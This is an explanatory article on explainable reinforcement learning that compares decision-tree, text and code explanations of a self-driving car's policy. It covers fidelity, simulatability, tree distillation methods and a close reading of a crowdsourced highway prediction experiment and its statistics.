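# Which Explanation Formats Let People Predict an Autonomous Agent's Next Actions

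## What is being explained, and how is a person's prediction tested?

An autonomous agent, such as a delivery robot, a game-playing program or a self-driving car, observes its situation and chooses a series of actions without a person selecting each one. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to make the behaviour of these agents understandable to people. Some of this research concerns how to present the rule that governs an agent. The rule can be shown as a branching diagram, a paragraph of English or lines of code, and a reader may find it easier to predict the agent's next move from one of these explanation formats than from another. To compare formats, researchers need a precise account of what an explanation covers and a way to test whether it helps people predict the agent's actions.

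### An agent on a highway

One example of an autonomous agent is a car that drives itself along a three-lane highway where all the traffic moves in the same direction. Its *state* is the description of the situation that it uses to choose its next action. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated highway where the state consists of the positions and velocities of the four closest cars, with four numbers per car and sixteen in all. An *action* is something the agent can do at a given step, such as speeding up or moving one lane to the left. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on the state. One line of a policy could be "If the car ahead is close and the left lane is free, move left."

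*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes policies that give exactly one action for each state, π(s) = a, from those that give a probability for each action, π(a|s). If the car has the second kind of policy and moves left in 70% of its visits to some state and brakes in the rest, even someone who knows the policy perfectly and predicts a left move every time will be wrong in 30% of those visits.

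In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward. The highway car earns reward for driving fast and safely and loses reward when it crashes. In most modern systems, the learned policy is stored in the weights of a neural network, so people can't simply read it.

Such an agent is harder to explain than a classifier, a program that gives one label to one input. Someone who wonders why a classifier labelled a photograph "dog" can look at the photograph. An agent's decisions are connected over time. Wells and Bednarz (2021) point out in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* that an explanation therefore often has to cover a group of actions that the agent took to avoid a later penalty. They add that these agents usually learn without examples in which a person has marked the right action,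 which leaves less human material for building a readable explanation.

Mistakes also become apparent late. Suppose the car moves into the right lane, gets boxed in behind a truck and hits it ten seconds later. The car was braking when it crashed, but the error may have been the lane change. Reinforcement learning researchers call tracing an outcome back to the responsible action the credit assignment problem. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) gives this problem as a reason why people struggle to understand the failures of these systems.

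Prediction also gets harder because an observer usually wants to know the next several actions. A person who predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, predicts all of the next five steps correctly only about 59% of the time. The policy gives the car's action in each state, but the next state also depends on what other drivers do, which the policy doesn't cover. Someone can understand the policy correctly and still predict the wrong sequence by misjudging the traffic.

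### What an explanation covers, and how true it is

A *local* explanation accounts for one action in one state, such as why a car braked just now, while a *global* explanation accounts for the agent's whole policy. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made the same distinction for machine learning in general, using a rejected loan application as their local example, and suggested that the two kinds serve different needs. Someone who wants to know why one decision was justified needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias across many decisions needs a global one.

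Local explanations are hard to combine into a global one. A common local method is the saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map. Getting a local explanation from a global one is easy. A reader who has a decision tree (a branching diagram of yes-or-no tests that ends in actions) for the whole policy can follow the branch that fits the current state to find the reason for the current action.

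However, a global explanation does not have to state every rule. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) treats *strategy summaries* as global explanations, although they show the agent's behaviour in only a few carefully selected states and leave the viewer to infer the rest.

It also matters where the explanation comes from. Some agents have a policy that people can read directly because it is a decision tree, a list of rules or an equation. For other agents, researchers fit a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the agent. Among the works that Saulières surveys, 10 learn a decision tree as the policy itself and 17 fit one as a surrogate.

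The simplest way to fit a surrogate is to run the trained agent, record each state and the action it took there, and train a tree to reproduce the pairs. But when the tree is run in the agent's place, its slightly different choices lead to states that the original agent never visited, so the tree has no data for them. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, use a standard remedy, the DAgger algorithm. It runs the surrogate, records what the original agent would have done in each state the surrogate reaches, adds these pairs to the data and fits the surrogate again, over several rounds.

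How well the imitation succeeds is its *fidelity*. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same main title as that of Saulières, uses the word for how faithful an explanation is to the model's true prediction. For an agent, one can count this as the share of states in which the surrogate chooses the action that the agent really takes:

fidelity = (states in which both give the same action) ÷ (all states checked)

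A surrogate's fidelity limits how accurately a person can predict the agent by following it. Someone who follows a surrogate with 90% fidelity without error will predict the agent correctly in 90% of the states checked. Fidelity also depends heavily on which states are chosen. If the car holds its lane and speed in 95 of 100 sampled states, the one-line surrogate "keep going" has 95% fidelity but misses every overtaking manoeuvre, which is probably what the reader wanted to know about.

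Fidelity concerns only actions, while two other terms, *soundness* and *completeness*, concern the content of the explanation. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues took both terms from an earlier study and applied them to software that sorts email. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree reduces soundness, because the explanation describes a different model. Explaining a model with 10,000 input features by the ten that count most for each prediction reduces completeness. On the highway, a correct list of the conditions for changing lanes would be sound but incomplete if it left out braking.

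High fidelity does not guarantee soundness. A network might react to how fast the gap ahead is closing, while its surrogate tree tests only how wide the gap is. In ordinary traffic the two quantities may be so closely correlated that the tree gives the same action as the network nearly every time, even though the network doesn't use the gap's width.

Kulesza and colleagues weigh these two principles against another, which is not to overwhelm the reader. A fully sound and complete account of a large policy could run to hundreds of pages. But shortening explanations can confound a comparison of formats. If the text version omits a rule that the diagram contains, a difference in people's predictions may come from the missing rule rather than the format. Tambwekar and Gombolay therefore derived all their formats from a single tree and chose them to be equally sound and complete.

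### Simulatability

Lipton objected that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, so he split it into narrower notions that one could check. One of these is *simulatability*. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can hold all of it in mind at once. More practically, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time.

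Lipton noted that simulatability covers two quantities, the size of the whole model and the work needed to produce one output. These can differ greatly in a decision tree. A full tree ten levels deep contains 1,023 tests, but finding the action for one state takes only ten, so the tree is easy to use even though surveying all of it is close to impossible. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He was writing mainly about supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples, and set reinforcement learning aside, but Kohler and colleagues later applied both quantities to policies.

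Lipton's notion concerns how much work it takes to go through a model's steps. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, which can be tested directly. For an agent, simulatability is how well a person can predict what it will do, given the explanation. This definition is looser than Lipton's in that it does not require the person to follow the model's own steps. Someone who correctly predicts that the car will brake, simply because any sensible driver would, gets full credit.

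### The prediction test

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined the basic task, which they named *forward simulation*. A person receives an input and an explanation and has to state the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the policy is about to drive the car into the vehicle ahead, "it crashes" is the right answer. For agents, Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a task in which the person receives a state s and an explanation E of the policy and has to pick the action π(s) from a list. The task can also cover the next several actions.

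A single round of questions would not show what the explanation contributed, since people arrive with ideas of their own about how cars behave. Researchers can deal with this by measuring twice. In the highway version of Tambwekar and Gombolay, the test runs as follows:

1. The participant watches a video of the car driving, with no explanation, and forms an impression of how it behaves.
2. The participant watches short clips of new situations and, for each, picks the car's next actions from a list of options.
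3. The participant receives an explanation of the policy in one format.
4. With the explanation to hand, the participant answers the prediction questions again.

The change between the two rounds estimates the effect of the explanation. Part of that change could come from seeing the same questions twice, but every group sees them twice, so practice alone should not favour one format over another.

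Hase and Bansal built a similar before-and-after test for classifiers that was stricter in several details. Participants studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour, predicted its output on new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted again. They could not look at the examples while predicting. Hase and Bansal kept the explained cases separate from the test cases because many local explanations reveal the output. They also balanced the test between cases the model got right and wrong, so that nobody could score well just by knowing the true answer.

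A global explanation of a policy changes the first of these concerns, because a tree for the whole policy covers every test state by design and the participant can keep it in view. The highway test therefore measures how well people can use an explanation in front of them, whereas Hase and Bansal measured what people had learned from explanations and could apply to new cases. The second concern applies fully to cars. If the car drives sensibly in most clips, a participant can do well by imagining a sensible driver, and only the clips in which the car behaves oddly reveal much about the explanation.

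Doshi-Velez and Kim also described *counterfactual simulation*, in which the person sees an input and its output and says what would have to change to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal instead changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still separates forward from counterfactual simulation in a similar way.

### Where the test stands among other evaluations

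Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels by how close they come to real use. In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task, such as engineers using an explanation to find faults in the car's driving. *Human-grounded* evaluation, which includes forward simulation, also uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it cheaply and in larger numbers. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a measurable proxy for the quality of an explanation.

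Kohler and colleagues evaluate policies without human participants. They use the time a computer needs to produce one action to approximate the effort of following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes to approximate the effort of reading all of it. These measures match Lipton's two quantities. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as plain sequential code, because otherwise a neural network would benefit from fast array operations that no human reader can perform. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such substitute measures most appropriate after experiments with people had validated them. Tests with people require similar caution, since success at predicting a simulated car in short clips does not by itself establish that an engineer would find the fault.

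The three levels do not distinguish between recording what people do and recording what they say. Asking participants to choose the better of two explanations is human-grounded, as is forward simulation, but it measures opinion. Gyevnar and Towers object that researchers in this field often declare an explanation successful based on such self-reports, which can shift with the wording of a question or the make-up of the sample. They still consider opinions useful for learning what people prefer. They also note drawbacks in the behavioural measures they list. In next-action prediction, the action can be easy to guess, and one correct prediction reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal.

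*Perceived usefulness* is how useful people say an explanation is, as opposed to simulatability, which is how well they can predict the agent's actions with it. A participant can find a text explanation clear and pleasant but misread one condition and predict the wrong lane for the car. Ratings alone would make that explanation look successful, so Tambwekar and Gombolay collected both predictions and ratings from the same participants.

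## How can one policy be written as a tree, as text and as code?

All four explanations in the highway experiment came from a single decision tree. A tree is convenient because a short program can turn its tests and actions into sentences or code without changing what the agent does. Getting the tree is harder, since reinforcement learning usually produces a neural network. Researchers either train a tree from the start or train a network and then fit a tree to it.

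### Training a tree from the start

Most training methods for these agents use gradient descent. They calculate how a tiny change in each number inside the policy would alter the reward, then shift all the numbers slightly in the direction that increases it. An ordinary tree gives these methods almost no useful information. If a tree tests whether the gap ahead is under 20 metres, lowering the threshold to 19.9 metres switches the answer from yes to no in the few states where the gap is between those values and has no effect in the rest.

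A *differentiable decision tree* gets around this by giving each test an answer between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Suárez and Lutsko introduced the idea in 1999 for models that learn from labelled data. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained such trees as policies. Each test computes

D = σ(α(p · x − c))

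Here x is the state, written as a list of numbers, and p holds a weight for each one. The product p · x is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights, and c is the threshold for that sum. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so D works as the probability of taking the "yes" branch. The factor α sets how sharp the test is. With α near 0 every test gives about 0.5, and with a very large α nearly every test gives almost exactly 0 or 1.

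Each leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, holds a probability for every action. The policy's output is a weighted sum over all the leaves, where each leaf's weight is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it.

Tambwekar and colleagues work through an example tree with three tests, four leaves and two actions, here called A and B. The state is (0.1, 0.4, 2, −0.3) and α is 1.

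- The first test uses only the third number, with a threshold of 3, and gives σ(2 − 3) ≈ 0.27.
- The test on its "yes" side weights the second number by 0.6 and the fourth by 0.5, with a threshold of 0, and gives σ(0.24 − 0.15) ≈ 0.52.
- The test on its "no" side weights the first number by 1 and the second by 0.5, with a threshold of 1, and gives σ(0.1 + 0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.33.

The two leaves that favour A have weights of about 0.13 and 0.49, and the two that favour B have weights of about 0.14 and 0.24. The agent therefore chooses A with probability of about 0.62 and B with probability of about 0.38.

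A person can't easily read a policy in this form, because every leaf counts a little and one test may mix all sixteen numbers of the highway state. Silva and colleagues therefore convert the tree once training is over:

1. They make every test sharp, so that D is either 0 or 1. This amounts to letting α grow without limit.
2. In each test they keep only the number with the largest weight, and divide the threshold by that weight so that it applies to the raw number.
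3. In each leaf they keep only the most probable action.

In the small case, the first test becomes "is the third number above 3?" and the test on its "no" side becomes "is the first number above 1?" The answer to both is no, which leads to A, the action the soft tree also favoured. But the test on the "yes" side no longer uses the fourth number. In a state where the second number is 0.4 and the fourth is −1, the soft version of that test computes 0.24 − 0.5 = −0.26 and leans towards "no", while the hard version checks only whether 0.4 is above 0, so the result is "yes".

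Such changes can barely affect performance or greatly reduce it. Silva and colleagues measured the average reward before and after conversion. In cart pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it fell from 500 to 499.5. In lunar lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, it fell from 97.9 to −88. Tambwekar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that conversion need not reduce performance, which holds for cart pole but not for lunar lander.

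A printout of the hard tree describes the agent's policy exactly if that tree then controls the car. If the soft tree stays in control, the hard tree that people read is only a surrogate for it.

Newer methods remove the conversion step. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) keep the tree hard throughout training. Their method rounds each test to 0 or 1 when the agent acts, and ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. People therefore read the same trees that the method trained, which have about 50 nodes (tests and leaves together) on average. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents the method with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) improves a hard tree by a different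 procedure. In 4 of its 17 test environments, one of the tree methods did better than the neural networks.

### Copying a neural network into a tree

The other route, *distillation*, fits a tree to a trained network's behaviour. The best-known method for policies is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It builds on DAgger, the round-by-round method for fitting surrogates. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

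Plain DAgger treats every disagreement between the tree and the network as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues instead use the network's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. They give each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected reward when the agent follows the network from that state, and the second term is the value of the worst available action. The weight is small on an empty road, where every action leads to much the same reward, and large close behind a truck, where the wrong action ends in a crash. VIPER runs the same rounds as DAgger, but it fits each new tree to a sample drawn from all the data so far, picking states in proportion to their weights. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

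The weighting makes the trees much smaller. For a perfect score on the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes and plain DAgger needed 7,967. VIPER needed 31 nodes for a simplified version of Pong and 3 for cart pole, where the tree is a single test that chooses between two actions. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check for safety. A tree of 769 nodes is small enough for that, but few people would read through its 384 tests. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) found that they perform poorly when a tree is a bad fit for the network.

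VIPER weights states by how much the choice of action affects reward, which isn't quite what someone predicting the network needs. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which a policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in every state but one and earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. High fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee good performance. For explanation, it matters more that good performance doesn't guarantee high fidelity. A distilled tree could earn as much reward as the network while often choosing differently in states where the choice hardly affects the reward, and a person who relied on the tree would mispredict the network in those states.

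Distillation can also introduce faults. When Bastani and colleagues checked their 31-node tree for simplified Pong, they found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't fail in that case, so anyone who read the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had this fault.

The highway experiment avoided these problems by using a tree that people had written. Tambwekar and Gombolay took it from 200 highway policies collected for the 2021 paper. Crowd workers had written these policies by filling in a chart of up to fifteen boxes with tests and actions from a fixed list. The chosen tree filled all fifteen boxes, with seven tests and eight leaves. Using a human-written tree let the experiment compare formats without the loss of fidelity that readers of a distilled tree would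 also have to cope with.

### One invented policy in four formats

The policy below is an invented example with the same shape as the tree in the experiment: three levels of tests, seven tests in all, and eight leaves. "Free" means that the lane exists and has room for the agent's car, and "slower" means slower than the agent's car. Five different actions fill the eight leaves. As a decision tree, the policy looks like this:

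```
                             Car ahead close?
                      yes /                     \ no
           Left lane free?                      Car ahead slower?
        yes /           \ no                  yes /           \ no
 Car ahead slower?  Right lane free?    Left lane free?   Right lane free?
    yes /  \ no        yes /  \ no        yes /  \ no        yes /  \ no
   Move    Keep       Move    Slow       Move    Keep       Move    Speed
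   left    going      right   down       left    going      right   up
```

A very simple grammar can turn it into templated text. The grammar writes each test as "If (condition), then (yes branch). Otherwise, (no branch)." Wherever a branch contains another test, it applies the same pattern again:

> If the car ahead is close, then if the left lane is free, then if the car ahead is slower, then move left. Otherwise, keep going. Otherwise, if the right lane is free, then move right. Otherwise, slow down. Otherwise, if the car ahead is slower, then if the left lane is free, then move left. Otherwise, keep going. Otherwise, if the right lane is free, then move right. Otherwise, speed up.

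For the simplified text, a person rewords and indents the rules:

```
When the car ahead is close:
    If the left lane is free:
        Move left if the car ahead is slower. If not, keep going.
    If the left lane is not free:
        Move right if the right lane is free. If not, slow down.
When the car ahead is not close:
    If it is slower:
        Move left if the left lane is free. If not, keep going.
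    If it is not slower:
        Move right if the right lane is free. If not, speed up.
```

Rewording the text can leave out cases that the tree covers. "Far away" sounds more natural than "not close", but a car at a middling distance is neither close nor far away.

The code listing has one line for each test, each "else" and each action:

```
if car_ahead_close:
    if left_lane_free:
        if car_ahead_slower:
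            move_left()
        else:
            keep_going()
    else:
        if right_lane_free:
            move_right()
        else:
            slow_down()
else:
    if car_ahead_slower:
        if left_lane_free:
            move_left()
        else:
            keep_going()
    else:
        if right_lane_free:
            move_right()
        else:
            speed_up()
```

Now suppose the car ahead is close but pulling away, a van fills the left lane, and the right lane is free. This policy moves the car right. Many drivers would keep going because the car ahead is leaving, so the reader needs the explanation, not just common sense, to predict this move.

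In the tree, the reader answers "yes" at the top and follows the line to "Left lane free?". Answering "no" there leads to "Right lane free?", and answering "yes" leads to "Move right". By following the lines, the reader can skip the other branches.

The templated text starts the same way, with a "yes" for the close car and a "no" for the left lane. The reader then has to find the "otherwise" that belongs to the left lane. The first "otherwise" in the paragraph is followed by an instruction to keep going, but it belongs to the test of whether the car ahead is slower. The second is the correct one, and it leads to the right lane and "move right". A reader who stops at the first will predict that the car keeps going, and won't notice the mistake because common sense suggests the same action.

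In the simplified text, the reader skips the line under "If the left lane is free" and continues at "If the left lane is not free". That line states its condition in full, so the reader doesn't have to match it to an earlier "if". In the code, as in the templated text, the reader has to pair an "else" with its "if", but the two have the same indentation. The table gives the counts for this one state, with the "yes" and "no" labels counted as words and a name such as `left_lane_free` counted as three words.

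| Format | Words in the whole explanation | Tests answered | Words passed over on other branches | Times the reader must match an "otherwise" or "else" to an earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 51 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Templated text | 72 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Simplified text | 83 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Code listing | 51 | 3 | 9 | 1, with indentation as a guide |

The gap widens for actions that come late in the listing. To reach "speed up", the reader skips 34 words in the code, 46 in the templated text and 51 in the simplified text, and still none in the tree. In the templated text, the "otherwise" that belongs to the first test is the fourth "otherwise" in the paragraph.

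These counts come from one invented policy, and real readers may skim, reread or guess. The counts also depend on the template's wording. A template that wrote "if the left lane is not free" instead of "otherwise" would produce longer text, but readers would not have to match the "otherwise" to its "if". If templated text does poorly in an experiment, the particular template may therefore be as much the reason as the use of prose.

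### Where policy text and code listings come from

Text descriptions of robot policies predate the highway experiment. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets a robot describe its policy and answer general and specific questions from its human co-workers. Hayes and Shah applied it to controllers made of hand-written conditions and to policies learned through reinforcement learning, including deep reinforcement learning. They built it partly because people who can open a robot's control code may still not find the part that matters for their work with the robot.

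Text that answers a specific question differs from text that describes the whole policy. If someone asked when the invented car slows down, a program could collect every path that ends in that action and produce "when the car ahead is close and neither the left lane nor the right lane is free". This works well for someone who wants to know about braking, but it is less convenient for predicting the next action in a given state, because the reader might have to check the descriptions of all five actions to find the one that applies.

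The two accounts of the highway experiment give different sources for its basic text. Tambwekar and Gombolay say a simple grammar generated it. The 2021 paper describes it as a policy description from the crowdsourced dataset, in which workers described their own trees in free-form English. Workers' descriptions of highway policies averaged about 92 words, compared with 72 in the invented example. The source affects what the experiment compared, because a worker may order or phrase rules in ways that a grammar would not.

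Converting free-form English back into a tree is harder than printing a tree as text. Tambwekar and colleagues trained a neural network to do this conversion, and it recovered the exact tree for about 81% of the highway descriptions.

Tambwekar and Gombolay included code for experts who debug agents. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* that decision trees and if-then-else code have the same structure, so translating one into the other loses nothing. A programmer can run the code on a recorded state, pause at the line where the car goes wrong and change it. Bastani and colleagues made this kind of repair to their Pong tree by adding one test at the top that picks a safer action in the region where the paddle had failed. In code, that would be one more "if" above the rest. Someone who has never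 programmed would have to learn what "else" and indentation mean before using the code to make a prediction.

### What does not fit in a single tree

A readable tree needs named features, such as "left lane free". The highway agent's state consists of sixteen positions and velocities, so someone has to define "free" and "close" in terms of those numbers before a tree can use the words. A tree trained on the raw numbers would contain tests like "is the second car's sideways position below 3.2?", and rewriting them as sentences would not make them much clearer.

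Images are even harder, because a single pixel rarely means anything. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues first reduced the screen to seven numbers, such as the position and velocity of the ball. Even with named features, someone watching a clip has to judge by eye whether the car ahead counts as close, and a wrong judgement leads to a wrong prediction in all four formats.

A more basic obstacle is that a tree has no memory and picks an action from the current state alone. Suppose the highway car should return to its original lane after overtaking. Two moments with identical traffic could then require different actions, depending on what happened earlier, but a tree that tests only the present traffic would pick the same action both times.

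Azeem and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a maze that can sense which directions are open but not where it is, so several cells look the same to it. In one kind of cell, it has to go up early in its journey and down later. The researchers represent such a policy as a small set of modes. Each mode has one tree that picks the action and another that picks the next mode, so the mouse's policy, which has two modes, takes four trees. To predict the mouse's next move, a person needs to know which mode it is in, and a short clip might not show that.

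The trees were still smaller than the usual tables. On one set of test problems, they were 13.5 times smaller on average for switching modes and 1.7 times smaller for choosing actions. For one of these problems, in which a rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel, the tables had 555 rows for switching modes and 50 for choosing actions. Azeem and colleagues could read the rules off the trees as a few English sentences, but the sentences alone did not make the behaviour clear. The researchers still had to work out that a rover which goes south, east, north and then west is going in circles.

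## Which format helped people most in the direct comparison?

In the highway experiment by Tambwekar and Gombolay, people who received the decision tree correctly predicted more of the car's actions than those who received either kind of text. The code listing beat the simplified text on one measure, and the article reports no difference between the code and the tree. However, the figures on computer science experience suggest most of the tree's advantage came from a minority of participants.

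### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The session took 18 minutes on average and paid $4. Participants first gave their age, gender and education, rated their experience with video games and computer science on a four-point scale, and filled in a short questionnaire on whether they learned better from pictures or from words.

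Each person then saw one of two introductory videos and, later, one of the four explanation formats, for eight possible combinations. If the groups were equal in size, about 58 people received each format and about 29 saw each combination. Both videos lasted a minute and showed the same policy driving the car, but the car reached a finish line in one and crashed in the other. Tambwekar and Gombolay wanted to find out whether a bad first impression would make people worse at using an explanation. The video stayed at the top of every page, so participants could watch it again.

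Tambwekar (2024) reports in *Human-Centered Specification and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Interactions* that the crowd workers who wrote the original highway policies had seen only pictures of the road. They never watched a car follow their rules, so their policies can make a car do things that no sensible driver would do.

The test used four eight-second clips, each set on a different part of the highway. The researchers chose them to cover different behaviours, such as overtaking on the left, holding speed in the same lane, and slowing down to change lanes. After each clip, participants picked the car's next actions from five options, including "none of the above". The other options each combined several actions, such as moving right and speeding up, or keeping the same speed and crashing into the car ahead, so someone who foresaw the lane change but not the change of speed would pick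 a wrong option. Someone guessing at random would average 0.8 correct answers out of four.

Participants rated how confident they were in each answer, both before and after they received their explanation.

### How the score works

The main measure combines right answers with confidence. Tambwekar and Gombolay compute it as

score = Σ cₐ,ᵢ δₐ,ᵢ − Σ c_b,ᵢ δ_b,ᵢ

Both sums cover the four questions. The letter a marks answers given after the explanation, and b marks answers given before it. δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The confidence c takes one of five values, from 0.2 for "not confident at all" to 1.0 for "extremely confident". Each sum ranges from −4 to +4, so the score ranges from −8 to +8.

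Suppose a participant starts with two right and two wrong answers, all at confidence 0.6. The first round gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. With the explanation, the participant gets three right at confidence 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, which gives 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0. The score is the difference between the two totals, 2.0 − 0 = 2.0.

A participant can score high without changing any answers. Someone who gets all four questions right both times, but whose confidence rises from 0.2 to 1.0, goes from a total of 0.8 to 4.0 and scores 3.2. That is higher than the score of the first participant, who learned to answer one more question correctly. The score can also be negative when the answers stay right. One participant complained that the code listing made them "second guess" their first choice. If such a person kept four right answers but their confidence dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, they would score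 −1.6.

The starting point matters too. Someone who begins with four right answers at full confidence can't score above zero, however good the explanation is.

The score also does not reward well-judged confidence. Someone who is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 per answer at confidence 0.6, but 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 at full confidence. Anyone who is right more than half the time therefore does best by claiming to be certain. This may not have changed how participants answered, but a format that makes people overconfident can raise their score.

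Because the score mixes two things, the article also uses three other measures: the number of right answers in the second round, that number weighted by confidence, and the unweighted change in right answers. The first is the easiest to interpret because confidence can't affect it.

### Tree, text and code compared

Tambwekar and Gombolay analysed each measure with a regression, which estimates the effect of the format while holding other factors constant. For the number of right answers, one of those factors was how many questions the person had answered correctly in the first round. The table gives the differences reported in the written results for the number of right answers, its confidence-weighted version and the score. A dash means that no difference was reported there.

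| Formats compared | Right answers out of 4, second round | Right answers weighted by confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and simplified text | 1.257 more with the tree | 0.571 more with the tree | 2.517 higher with the tree |
| Tree and templated text | 1.138 more with the tree | 0.480 more with the tree | – |
| Code and simplified text | – | – | 1.414 higher with the code |
| Tree and code | – | – | – |
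| Code and templated text | – | – | – |
| Simplified and templated text | – | – | – |

The tree's lead over both kinds of text is large for such a short test. A difference of 1.257 questions out of four is 31 percentage points. Confidence alone doesn't explain the lead. At a confidence of 0.8, turning a wrong answer into a right one raises the score by 1.6, so 1.257 extra right answers would add about 2.0 points, which is most of the tree's 2.517-point lead over simplified text.

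The case for code is weaker. People who received the code listing scored higher than people who received simplified text, but the article reports no difference in how many questions they got right. They may have gained confidence more than accuracy, or they may have started from a lower level. The statistical evidence is also weaker. The estimated difference is 1.414, with a standard error (the typical amount an estimate would vary from one sample of people to another) of 0.555. This gives a p-value of about 0.011, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 1.1% of the time if the formats were equally good. Because there are six pairs of formats to compare, a common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by six, which gives about 0.8%. The code result would miss this stricter threshold, but the tree's differences would all pass it.

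The tree and code may not work equally well, even though the experiment found no significant difference between them. The tree beat simplified text by 1.1 points more than code did. If the groups were similar in size and spread, the standard error of that gap would be about 0.56, which would put the gap almost exactly at the usual threshold for significance. The experiment doesn't establish whether the tree is better than code or whether both help by showing the structure of the rules.

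Simplifying the text brought no reported benefit. Tambwekar and Gombolay included this format partly to check whether rewording and indentation would help, but its readers did worse than the tree group by about as much as readers of the templated paragraph did. With indentation, readers no longer need to match each "otherwise" to its condition, so it should have helped somewhat if that matching were the main difficulty. Perhaps it is harder to find the right branch among several similarly worded lines, which readers of the simplified text still had to do.

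Some people didn't use the text. One participant, who claimed to be better at visual learning, relied on the introductory video and ignored the explanation. Results can therefore differ between formats because of how willing people are to read the explanation, as well as how well they understand it. Both matter for someone who has to predict a real agent. Across the whole sample, though, self-reported learning style had no significant effect on any measure, and self-described visual learners did not gain noticeably more from the tree than others did.

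All these measures come from the same four questions answered twice, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The unweighted change in correct answers would show most directly how much each format improved people's predictions. The article graphs this change and lists format and gender as significant factors, but its text gives no estimates for individual pairs of formats.

### Does the tree help people without computer science experience?

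Of the 231 participants, 46 (about one in five) reported some computer science experience. The researchers expected experience to matter because code resembles what programmers read every day. They conclude that trees and code do better relative to text as experience increases.

For participants with little experience, the estimated scores relative to simplified text were −2.160 for the tree and −1.436 for the code listing. According to the article, these estimates show that this group had better relative prediction scores with simplified text.

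The numbers might be direct comparisons of the formats, which would mean that inexperienced people scored 2.160 points lower with the tree than with simplified text. Or they might be *interaction terms*, which measure how much a difference between formats changes from one group of people to another. For example, if a tree gives programmers 3 more points than text and gives everyone else 1 more point, the interaction term for everyone else is −2, even though they also do better with the tree.

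A direct comparison is hard to reconcile with the main result. If 185 people scored 2.160 points lower with the tree and the average over all 231 was still 2.517 points higher, the 46 experienced people would have to score about 21 points higher with it on average, but the largest possible difference between two scores is 16. This calculation assumes that each format had a similar share of experienced people, but a moderately uneven split would not bring the required difference down to 16.

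The first account of the experiment supports the other reading. In its appendix, Tambwekar and colleagues present the experience results as interaction effects, and they add matching estimates for the number of right answers. Relative to the tree, those estimates are +1.012 for simplified text and +1.043 for templated text among people with little experience. In a standard regression of this kind, the main estimates would then describe the people with some experience. Adding the interaction term gives the estimate for the rest:

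| Advantage | People with some experience | People with little experience |
|---|---|---|
| Tree over simplified text, score | 2.517 | 0.357 |
| Code over simplified text, score | 1.414 | −0.022 |
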